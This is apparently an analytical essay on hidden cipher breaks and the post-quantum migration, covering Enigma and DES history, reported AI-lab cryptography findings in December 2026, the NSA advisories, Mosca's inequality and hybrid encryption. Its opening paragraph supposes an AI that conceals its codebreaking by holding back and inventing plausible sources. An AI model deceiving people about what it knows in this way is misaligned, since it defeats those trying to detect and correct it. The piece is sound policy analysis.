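The rival has to hide that it has broken the cipher, because the defender could end the attack by switching ciphers. It may still reveal this by acting on things it should not know. Suppose the host normally guesses the embassy's real quota in half of all negotiations. If it reads the cables and always uses them, it might succeed nine times in ten. The ministry's analysts would then have an 80% chance of noticing after eight negotiations, with less than a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the host held back and succeeded only 60% of the time, the analysts would need about 150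 negotiations for the same chance of noticing. An AI better than the best intelligence analysts would presumably be good at judging when to hold back and at inventing a plausible source for whatever it did use.

The ministry could also set a trap by sending the embassy a cable about a defector who doesn't exist, then watching whether the host's police start looking for one. A careful rival would do nothing until it had confirmed the story elsewhere. That caution limits the damage, since secrets the rival is afraid to use are worth less to it. But the rival can save its advantage for a crisis, when using it once may be worth losing the source.

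### Enigma, DES and public-key cryptography

The German armed forces encrypted their radio messages with the Enigma machine, which in its usual wartime form had about 1.6 × 10^20 settings. Polish mathematicians first broke it in 1932, and British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read large amounts of its traffic from 1940. When decrypted messages revealed a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, the Allies often sent an aircraft to fly over it before they attacked, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them.

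German naval officers became suspicious, especially after losing a string of supply ships in 1941. Their signals experts investigated more than once and each time decided that Enigma was secure, blaming the losses on spies, radar or direction-finding. They accepted that an enormous effort could break it in theory, but did not believe anyone would make that effort. In February 1942 the navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic U-boats, which stopped Bletchley Park from reading their messages for ten months. The navy kept using Enigma until the end of the war, and the codebreaking became widely known only in 1974.

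The Royal Navy made a similar mistake. German codebreakers read much of its convoy traffic in 1942 and early 1943. The Admiralty replaced the cipher in June 1943, after decrypted German messages showed that the Germans were reading it. Reading a rival's traffic is one of the best ways to learn of a break, but a state with the weaker AI is less likely to manage it.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then counts how often each difference appears between the two ciphertexts. If some differences are too common, the attacker can work out parts of the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. Four years later Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the Data Encryption Standard at IBM, revealed that his team had known of it in 1974 and had built the cipher to resist it. After talking to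 the NSA, IBM kept the method secret because it worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the United States' lead in cryptography. Designers elsewhere kept building ciphers without knowing about the attack. FEAL, which researchers at the Japanese phone company NTT published in 1987, was very weak against it.

At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis argued in 1970 that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised what is essentially RSA in 1973. A year later Malcolm Williamson found the key-exchange method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. GCHQ acknowledged this work only in 1997. The secret was a new kind of cryptography rather than a broken cipher, but outsiders had no more sign of it than the Germans had of the codebreaking at Bletchley Park. GCHQ's lead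 was also fairly short, as academics caught up with Cocks in about four years and with Williamson in about two.

### The warnings of December 2026

The most recent secret came from AI companies and was kept for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks with the US government since the summer. They told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption.

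By late November, people outside the labs were speculating about unpublished breaks. In *Every call* (2026), an imagined phone conversation with a financial journalist, Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of one coming result that would not endanger any system in use, and that he had heard rumours of breaks that would. He had no specific information about these breaks, but took the rumours seriously because many earlier ones about the labs' mathematics had proved correct. He added that it would be "astonishing good luck" if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians unharmed. OpenAI's instruction to its researchers to avoid such work became public on 30 November. int08h quotes the accompanying warning from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, that a breakthrough involving encryption could "melt the internet".

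The US government published two statements on 2 December. One was an NSA notice, reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, which said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agency called this, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, "a significant threat" and told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The other, a joint statement by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director, said that the disclosures "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

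Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They are compatible if an attack exists but is expensive, or needs more work before anyone can use it. The statements were also written for different readers. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, and that most people have no such secrets. An attack that becomes practical in ten years is a serious threat to the agency but hardly matters to someone buying shoes online.

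The NSA had also briefed Britain's NCSC. The NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was "new" and "valid" but posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, advising most users to take "a measured approach".

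In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers Anthropic had published that week. They did not name any algorithm, and said they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

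They also said that the weaknesses "have always existed", so a rival could have found them earlier and been reading some traffic ever since. None of the public statements covers whether that has happened, and the affected systems would have no record of it. VandeHei adds that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

### Reading the advice for clues

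Engineers who had to decide what to replace tried to work out from the advisory which algorithm was affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded within hours that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". His first clue was that AI companies had made the discovery. A new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a machine to run it on, and the advisory mentioned no progress on building one, so the attack probably runs on ordinary computers.

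Then he looked at which algorithms the NSA told people to search for in their systems. The list includes every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. It also includes pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about 256 bits. RSA is not on the list, and the NSA suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys, or P-384, for systems that cannot yet use post-quantum signatures. Valsorda reads "immediate and widespread" as a hint that the attack is barely practical and that few organisations could afford it.

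Bellovin similarly reasoned that if RSA is still acceptable, the AI systems have probably made no progress on factoring, unless they have proved that it is hard. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) is more cautious about drawing conclusions from the NSA's list. The NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not show that it is insecure. This point applies well to the curve Ed25519, which was never on the list, but it doesn't explain why the NSA was suddenly in such a hurry.

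Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, gave the broader advice that people should assume a problem with "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". He said he had received a briefing but could not share all the details. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) takes his advice to mean that both methods could be at risk. Prince knows more than Valsorda or Bellovin, who were working from public documents. But organisations have to replace both methods anyway because of quantum computers, so his advice makes sense even if the labs weakened only one. All three were giving their own interpretations, and neither the government nor the labs has confirmed any of them.

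The most specific rumour, reported by Cook (2026) in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, is that a new algorithm lowers the security of an N-bit elliptic curve from N/2 bits to N/3. A 256-bit curve would then offer about 85 bits of security instead of 128, and P-384 would offer 128 instead of 192. Cook estimates that the energy for one attack would cost around $100 million, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion under different assumptions. The low end is plausible, because 2^85 guesses at the energy per guess of a good Bitcoin-mining chip would use a little over 100 gigawatt-hours, which costs roughly $10 million. The rival imagined earlier, which can test 10^24 keys a second, would finish in under a minute.

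The rumour is consistent with both official statements. If it is right, a criminal could not afford to attack ordinary people, but an intelligence agency could afford to read a few conversations. Bitcoin might not provide a warning that the 256-bit curve protecting its coins had been broken. Anyone who broke the curve could take the coins, but large thefts would show everyone that it had failed, so a state that wanted to read diplomatic cables would have good reason to leave the coins alone.

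### Whether the NSA already knew

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the labs found an attack the NSA had been using for years. In 2005 the NSA urged people to switch from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later it dropped P-256 from its approved list, put RSA back, and told suppliers who had not yet switched not to spend much on doing so. The NSA said this was because quantum computers were coming, but those would break RSA too, so Wang thinks the agency must have been worried about something specific to elliptic curves.

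Koblitz and Menezes (2015), one of whom had co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, called the advice to suppliers "puzzling and unexpected". Matthew Green's *A riddle wrapped in a curve* explained why a secret advance would be dangerous. Elliptic curves can have short keys because the best known attacks are so slow, but using such short keys "leaves no room for error". Even modest progress by the NSA's mathematicians would endanger the smallest curves first.

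Wang adds two more recent clues. The NSA seems confident that P-384 is safe for now. New attacks tend to improve, so that confidence would be odd if the NSA had learned of the attack only weeks ago. The NSA and GCHQ also opposed hybrid encryption, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both. Wang suggests they knew the elliptic curve added little.

None of these clues is strong. The 2015 list also dropped AES-128 in favour of AES-256, which suggests that the agency was keeping the versions it had already required for top-secret material. It may have recommended P-384 as a stopgap only because most software already supports it. Valsorda points out that the December notice allows a hybrid that uses a 256-bit curve. He thinks this makes it more believable that the agency wanted to keep systems simple, as it originally said. Whitehouse called the discovery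 new, but a codebreaking agency that had known of it would be unlikely to say so. RSA's return remains the hardest clue to explain.

Outsiders have sometimes made a more convincing case. Freedom to Tinker's *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?*, by Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger, summarises a 2015 paper about the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Many servers used the same few prime numbers, so an agency could do a huge calculation once for each prime and then decrypt individual connections with little extra computation. Halderman, Heninger and twelve colleagues concluded that many users were probably vulnerable to attackers with a state's resources. They could estimate how much computation the attack needed because the mathematics was public, and leaked documents had already shown that the NSA was decrypting such traffic somehow. If only a rival's AI had found an attack, the defender would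 have neither the mathematics nor leaked documents to work from.

### The dispute over secrecy

Some weeks before its public warning, the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to stop research on cryptography and to leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to the *New York Times* account summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. VandeHei, writing a day earlier, found it unclear whether every company had complied.

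The NSA is considering rules that would go further. Reuters' sources say the rules would require people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work to hold US security clearances, and would give the agency a first look at any significant finding. Some cryptographers from other countries could then lose access to their own results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the kind of decision the government was right to make.

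One reason for secrecy is intelligence officials' fear, reported by VandeHei, that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make its own progress. A public warning about a broken cipher can also help a rival that has stolen nothing. Anthropic's model made progress on AES only after a researcher pushed it to keep trying, and a rival that knows an attack on 256-bit curves probably exists will push its own AI much harder. The government could hardly keep the cipher's name out of the warning, since people need to know which one to replace.

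Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in *Fortune* that week for disclosing discoveries carefully but against slowing the research. She thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese labs kept working, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field.

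Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in their joint statement to defend testing their models on ciphers. They also say they have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks. The Rupture Brief finds this uncomfortable, because the labs are using an argument for open research to defend findings that nobody outside the labs can examine. But Goldwasser's argument is mainly against stopping the search, and a lab can keep searching while it withholds the details of an attack for a few months to give people time to replace the affected ciphers. If it stopped searching, a rival would have time to find the next flaw first.

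Showing a finding to the NSA first would create another problem for every other government. The agency defends American communications but also breaks foreign ones, and it could use the finding for both. If publication were delayed, a foreign ministry couldn't tell whether the delay was meant to protect its cables or to give the NSA time to read them.

### Whether a defender would find the same flaw

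Two labs independently found weaknesses within a few months of each other, which suggests that a third lab of similar ability could too. An earlier and clearer example came in October, when models at the same two labs refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis about a day apart. Today's models learn from much the same papers and work in similar ways, so they may reach the same ideas at about the same time.

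The joint statement doesn't say whether the two labs found the same flaws. The overlap would help estimate how many flaws both labs missed, much as ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose, as an invented example, that one lab found five flaws, the other found four, and two were on both lists. The second lab found two-fifths of the first lab's flaws, so its four are perhaps two-fifths of all the flaws there are. That makes about ten in total, three of which neither lab has found. If the labs think alike, their lists will overlap more than chance would suggest, and the true total will be higher. A rival whose AI works differently might find the flaws that both labs missed.

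Studies of software flaws give some idea of how often people independently found the same flaw before AI was used in the search. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, covers about 200 flaws that their discoverers had kept private and written attacks for. Outsiders found about 5.7% of them within a year, and the flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, covers more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phone software and an encryption library, and estimates that a second person finds 15% to 20% of such flaws within a year.

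The two studies measured different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from a skilled group that wanted them to stay usable, while Herr, Schneier and Morris counted bugs in popular software that many people were searching in return for rewards. Neither study could count the times that someone found a flaw and told nobody. Research on the mathematics of ciphers used to resemble RAND's case, with few people searching and long gaps between discoveries. With thousands of copies of an AI working on a handful of famous ciphers, it may come to resemble the case of popular software, or move faster than either.

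Wang argues that the NSA has less reason to hide an attack once AI models anywhere can rediscover it, because the danger to the country's own communications then outweighs the value of reading other people's. The same reasoning applies to other agencies, but only if their own state's systems depend on the broken cipher. A rival that has already moved its government to a different cipher can keep the attack secret without endangering its own communications.

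The cipher-breaking benchmark from July gives some evidence of what a defender with a weaker AI would miss. Among full-strength schemes with no known practical attack, GLM-5.2 broke about half as many as Claude Mythos 5, so a ministry that relied on GLM-5.2 would have missed at least half of what Mythos 5 could break. More attempts would probably have narrowed the gap. But flaws that need new mathematics are likely to be harder for the weaker model to find, and a rival could exploit them until the ministry's AI could find them too.

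Such a ministry depends on somebody else to tell it that its cipher has been broken. In December the NCSC learned of the discovery from the NSA, while most other governments got a public warning that did not name any broken algorithm. If a rival's laboratory had made the discovery, they would probably have got no warning.

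## Replacing ciphers in time: the post-quantum migration

If a state learns that a cipher has failed, it still has to replace that cipher in every device that uses it. Step 3 of the argument is that the state can finish replacing it before the secrets behind the cipher lose their value. The one large precedent is the replacement of RSA and elliptic curves, which governments have already begun because a quantum computer could break both. Many plan to finish in 2035, 41 years after the mathematician Peter Shor showed how such a computer would break them.

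### What Shor's algorithm does to RSA and elliptic curves

Shor turned factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats. In the earlier example of 77, dividing the powers of 12 by 77 leaves the remainders 12, 67, 34, 23, 45 and 1, which then repeat. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 34. The full cycle ends at 1, so 34² must also leave a remainder of 1, and 34² − 1, or 33 × 35, is a multiple of 77. 33 shares the factor 11 with 77, and 35 shares the factor 7. Some starting numbers, such as 10, don't work, but the attacker can try another.

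For 2,048-bit RSA, the cycle's length, r, typically has hundreds of digits, so an ordinary computer can't step through the cycle. A quantum computer prepares a combination of enormously many exponents and calculates the remainders for all of them together. Measuring at that point would give one random remainder, which doesn't reveal r. Shor added a step called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except near multiples of 1/r. For 77, the measurement might give about 0.833, or 5/6, from which an ordinary computer can work out that r is 6.

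Elliptic curves have a similar weakness. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key *Q* is a known point *G* added to itself *d* times. The quantum computer examines sums of *a* copies of *G* and *b* copies of *Q*. The sum stays the same whenever *a* goes up by *d* and *b* goes down by one, and the computer uses this repetition to find *d*. AES has no repetition of this kind, so Grover's search remains the best known general quantum attack on it.

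Longer RSA keys add little protection against a quantum computer. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key takes 1,399 error-corrected qubits, and that a 4,096-bit key takes 2,692 and about six times as many of the most demanding operations. On an ordinary computer, the same doubling multiplies the attacker's work by more than a billion.

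### How large a quantum computer it would take

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer has to combine many of them to make one reliable qubit. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, assumed one error per thousand operations and estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits. Estimates have fallen quickly since then.

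| Date of estimate | Target | Type of qubit | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | Under 1 million |
| February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting, denser wiring | Under 100,000 |
| March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Superconducting | About 500,000 |
| March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Neutral atoms | 19,000 to 26,000 |
| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 |

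The February design, called Pinnacle, comes from the Sydney startup Iceberg Quantum, according to the think tank R Street. The newest figure, from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), is for a run of 3.14 days. The hardware of cat qubits suppresses one of the two main kinds of error, so they need less error correction.

These numbers are not directly comparable, because a design with fewer qubits often needs better ones. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that Pinnacle would have to connect each qubit to ten others and run for nearly a month. It says a simpler machine with half a million qubits is likely to be more feasible.

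Quantum computers would probably break elliptic curves before RSA, because elliptic curves use shorter numbers. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 67,000 to 102,000 atoms, about four times as many as breaking a 256-bit curve. Against published attacks that use ordinary computers, though, the 256-bit curve is stronger than RSA-2048.

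Nobody is known to have built a machine on this scale. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the US Office of Management and Budget says one may arrive in the coming decade. A rival with superhuman engineers might need less time.

### The search for replacements

The NSA announced in 2015 that it would move to quantum-resistant algorithms, but Bellovin notes on SMBlog that no standardised and carefully examined ones existed yet. NIST invited proposals in December 2016. Researchers sent in 82 over the following year, and NIST accepted 69 as complete. It published all the designs, and anyone could try to break them. NIST cut the field to 26 in 2019 and to 15 in July 2020, then chose four winners in July 2022. In August 2024 it published the first three standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

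Two well-regarded candidates failed very late in the selection process. One was Rainbow, a 2005 design that was among the three signature finalists. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, which a forger has to solve. In February 2022, five months before NIST chose the winners, the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack that broke Rainbow's smallest version on a laptop.

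The other was SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys that relied on a secret route through a vast network of elliptic curves. Finding a route between two given curves still appears to be hard. But for both parties to arrive at the same key, each also had to publish where its secret route sent certain points. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven showed how to use those points to recover the route. The attacker guesses a short stretch of it and builds a two-dimensional object from the guess. The object splits into two curves only if the guess is right, so the attacker can check each guess and find the route piece by piece.

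Castryck and Decru released the attack in July 2022, the same month that NIST advanced SIKE to a further round. On one core of an ordinary processor, the attack broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour and the largest in about 21 hours, so larger keys would not have fixed the weakness. It relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

Researchers also badly weakened a third scheme, GeMSS, so within about two years three of the 15 candidates from July 2020 had failed or nearly failed. Public review removed all three before any government relied on them, but only after Rainbow had been public for 17 years and SIKE for 11. If NIST had finished its contest in five years, it could have standardised Rainbow.

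As with HAWK, specialists working on SIKE had overlooked mathematics that was already available. A widely read AI might have connected Kani's theorem to SIKE years earlier, and a state that owned such an AI would not have published the result. Strong AI would help reviewers finish sooner, but a state that needs a new cipher within months can't take anything close to the eight years that passed between NIST's call for proposals and its standards.

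### Recorded traffic and forward secrecy

Because adversaries can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have the means ("harvest now, decrypt later"), work on replacing public-key methods began before anyone could break them. The NSA said in December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Diplomatic text takes little storage. An embassy that exchanges 1,000 cables of 10 kilobytes a day produces under 4 gigabytes a year, so 25 years of its ciphertext would fit on a memory card.

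Forward secrecy is a partial defence. The two ends create fresh key pairs for each session and destroy the private keys afterwards, so someone who seizes the ministry's computer next year finds no key that opens last year's sessions. In older systems without forward secrecy, every sender encrypted to the same long-lived RSA public key, and whoever obtained the matching private key could read everything ever sent to it.

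Forward secrecy protects recorded messages if a rival later steals a long-term key, but not if new mathematics lets the rival break the key-exchange method. The recording includes the temporary public keys, from which the rival could then recalculate the private keys that the two ends destroyed. It may still have to break each session's key separately. If breaking one key costs $100 million, as Cook estimated for the rumoured attack on 256-bit curves, reading a year of cables from an embassy that makes a new key every day would cost $36.5 billion. That protection is fragile because attacks get cheaper, and some, like the 2015 attack on Diffie–Hellman, use one large calculation to break many keys.

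### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the timing problem to three numbers. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the old method. Data are exposed if

x + y > z.

Suppose a cable naming an informant must stay secret for 25 years, and the ministry finishes its migration at the end of 2030. Counting from December 2026, the secrecy period x is 25 years and the migration time y is about 4 years. The sum is 29 years, so the ministry is safe only if nobody can break the old method before about the end of 2055.

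If a rival instead builds a suitable quantum computer in late 2036, z is 10. The rival can then read every recorded cable sent with the old method between late 2011 and the end of 2030, all of which would still be sensitive. Finishing the migration in 2035 would expose another five years of cables. Finishing it tomorrow would protect only four of the 19 years, because embassies have already sent the cables from the other 15.

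A cable that sets out next week's negotiating position is much easier to protect. It has to stay secret for only a short time, so x is close to zero, and any migration that finishes before the current cipher is broken protects all such cables.

If the break arrives without warning, z is zero and the inequality holds for every message, however short its life. The rival can then read x + y years of traffic while it still matters, plus the traffic sent during any delay before the defender learns of the break.

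| | 25-year secrets | One-week secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Migration takes four years, defender learns at once | 29 years of traffic | 4 years and a week |
| Migration takes a month, defender learns at once | 25 years and a month | About 5 weeks |
| Migration takes a month, defender learns after two years | 27 years and a month | 2 years and 5 weeks |

Cutting the migration from four years to one month greatly reduces the danger to short-lived secrets but only slightly reduces the danger to long-lived ones. If a ministry can switch within a month, nearly all the remaining danger to its short-lived secrets comes from not knowing that it needs to switch.

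Migration can't protect cables that a rival has already recorded, as the KGB found with Venona. The ministry can re-encrypt its own archive, but the rival's copy stays under the old cipher. The ministry can only make the contents less harmful, for example by moving an informant abroad or abandoning a plan. It must do so without knowing which cables the rival will read first.

### Where the migration stands

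Most published deadlines predate the December warning, and governments set them with quantum computers in mind.

| Who | What has to change | By when |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US civilian agencies, most important systems | Key agreement, then signatures | End of 2030, end of 2031 |
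| European Union | High-risk systems, then most others | End of 2030, end of 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Highest-priority systems, then everything | Start of 2031, 2035 |
| US national security systems | Everything | 2035 |

The 2027 purchasing rule applies to the networks that carry classified and military traffic. According to Mondaq, the rule comes from a policy of the committee that governs those networks, and the 2035 end date comes from a 2022 presidential memorandum. A device that a ministry of defence bought in 2026 could therefore still use elliptic curves for years.

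President Trump's order of June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets a 2030 deadline only for key agreement, and only in the systems that agencies rate as most valuable or sensitive. It leaves out national security systems. OMB still gives agencies until 2035 to finish the rest, although news reports, including Otto's, describe the order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. OMB's schedule also indicates why migrations are slow, since agencies are to spend 2026 and 2027 mostly on planning and finding out where they use cryptography before beginning pilots.

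Key agreement comes before signatures in the migration because a rival can save an encrypted cable and decrypt it in 2040. Learning to forge a signature in 2040 won't help the rival if the ministry stopped accepting that kind of signature in 2031. After the December advisory, Valsorda still put confidentiality first but moved signatures from "later" to "now".

KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) reports that Britain's NCSC called for urgent action on 2 December and kept its 2031 target. The EU's member states agreed on their roadmap in 2025. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, tracks similar plans in dozens of countries.

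In February 2025, a Chinese standards institute opened its own international call for new ciphers. If the Chinese government ends up using different ciphers from the US government, it could exploit a flaw in ML-KEM without leaving its own diplomatic cables open to the same attack.

Adoption of post-quantum cryptography is very uneven. Cloudflare reported in late 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled already used post-quantum key agreement. A few companies control the main browsers and the largest server networks, so they could turn it on with a software update. Post-quantum signatures are barely in use. They are needed for certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a given site or person. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) cites one security vendor as saying that 95% of the certificates it sees among its customers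 use RSA-2048 and none are post-quantum. The figure covers only one company's customers, but the contrast is so large that a better sample would probably show it too.

The fastest change under way is on the web. On 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256 keys, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published 102 days earlier on 3 December. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) counted about one in four unexpired web certificates under such authorities. Most sites will change over at a routine renewal without their operators noticing.

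This is encouraging evidence for step 3, but it comes from an unusually easy case. Web certificates expire within months, servers renew them automatically, and one browser maker can set a deadline for everyone. Chrome's rule exempts private authorities, which many organisations run for their internal networks, so a ministry with its own authority has to do the work itself. The websites are also only moving to RSA or a larger elliptic curve, so they will have to move again to adopt post-quantum signatures.

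### Crypto-agility

A ministry that expects to replace its ciphers more than once can build systems that make replacement easy. OMB says programs should call a replaceable library and read the cipher's name from a settings file, so that an administrator can change the cipher without rewriting code. The two ends of a link should be able to compare which ciphers they support and choose the best. The hardware that stores keys also has to handle new key types and sizes, and the NSA, according to gHale, wants buyers to insist on spare memory and processing power for future algorithms.

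Agility also makes downgrade attacks possible. When two devices negotiate a cipher, an attacker on the line can alter their messages so that each believes the other supports only an old, weak one. Administrators can prevent this by configuring devices to refuse the weak cipher, but only after the last old device is out of use.

The order to switch ciphers needs protection too. If the rival can forge the ministry's signature, it could tell every embassy to adopt a cipher it can break. A careful ministry would sign such orders with a method that doesn't depend on lattices or curves, such as SLH-DSA. Its signatures are large and slow to produce, but the ministry would need very few of them.

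A system that can switch ciphers still needs another cipher to switch to. For key agreement, ML-KEM was the only post-quantum method NIST had standardised by mid-2026. NIST chose a second, HQC, in March 2025, but OMB still listed it as a future option 15 months later. HQC relies on error-correcting codes instead of the lattices ML-KEM uses. CIRG urged NIST and other bodies to standardise more methods with diverse designs, even if some are less efficient.

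### Hybrid encryption

A hybrid lets a ministry avoid staking everything on one method. The two ends agree on one secret s₁ with an elliptic curve and another, s₂, with ML-KEM. They then compute the session key as

K = H(s₁, s₂),

where H is a scrambling function that gives no useful output to anyone who lacks either input.

In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested the post-quantum scheme SIKE on real web connections, always combining it with an elliptic-curve key exchange. When SIKE was broken three years later, anyone who had recorded that traffic would still have had to break the elliptic curve to read it. In the most common hybrid today, the elliptic curve adds only 32 bytes to a public key of more than a kilobyte.

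National agencies disagree about whether to use hybrids. The French and German agencies recommend them for key agreement because the post-quantum methods are new and may have undiscovered weaknesses. The British agency accepts them as a temporary step. The NSA long preferred ML-KEM alone, though its December advisory permits a hybrid. OMB lets agencies choose but calls hybrids "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". Using two methods requires more code to get right, and someone will have to remove the old one later.

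The recent discoveries weaken both sides' arguments. If the rumours about 256-bit curves are true, the elliptic-curve half of the usual hybrid adds much less security than the French and German agencies had assumed. But Anthropic's lattice result makes it harder to argue that ML-KEM is safe on its own for decades. CIRG's advice suits this situation better than any agency's. CIRG recommends the highest security level each application can support, and encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations.

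For an embassy, that could mean combining ML-KEM-1024 with Classic McEliece, the modern version of Robert McEliece's 1978 system. A McEliece public key is about a megabyte, which is awkward for a website but easy for a ministry to send to each post every day. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's AI has a 10% chance of breaking each method. If the two chances were independent, it would have a 1% chance of breaking both. But an AI that can break one is probably very good at mathematics, so perhaps it would then have a 50% chance of breaking the other. The risk would then be 5%, which is a pessimistic figure but still half the risk of using one method.

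The ministry can do better by mixing in a third secret that a courier delivers. Even if the rival breaks every public-key method, it then can't read the cables unless it also steals that secret or breaks the symmetric cipher. American policy discourages this approach. OMB tells civilian agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys, and a 2025 Department of War memorandum, as summarised by Mondaq, phases them out by the end of 2030. The phase-out apparently applies to keys that people distribute in advance, not to AES itself. Such keys are hard to distribute and track, so the policy may make sense for an organisation with millions of users, but it makes less sense for 200 embassies that couriers already visit, particularly if the feared opponent is an AI that finds new mathematical attacks.

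### Equipment that nobody can update

Some devices can't take a new cipher. Many computers contain a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, that holds the key that proves the machine's identity. Garrett notes that most of these chips that are more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. Many devices also have a manufacturer's public key permanently fixed in the hardware and run only software whose signature matches it. A rival that learns to forge that signature can write software that the device accepts as genuine, and the owner may have no way to change the key.

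Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that an intelligence agency's communications or a military command system may have to run for decades. Engineers can sometimes put a new encryption device between an old radio and the line, which protects the messages but leaves the radio's software exposed. When that isn't enough, the owner has to buy a replacement. OMB tells agencies to identify systems that can't support post-quantum or hybrid methods and to replace or retire those first.

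How urgent the migration is depends on what else the rival could do. Garrett estimates that someone holding a security chip could extract its key for a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, keeping a P-256 key in the chip is still safer than keeping a stronger key on a disk, where a hacker could copy it. This reasoning works well for a laptop that might get stolen, but less well for a device in a locked embassy, because a mathematical attack doesn't require physical access to the chip.

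### Three decades of warning, or a few months

The threat from quantum computing has developed slowly and publicly. NIST began looking for replacement ciphers 22 years after Shor's discovery and took eight more to publish the first ones. Governments then gave themselves another 11 years to install them. Anyone could follow the danger, because researchers published estimates of the machine required and companies advertised how many qubits they had built. A large secret programme would still need laboratories, specialised equipment and physicists, which a foreign intelligence service might notice.

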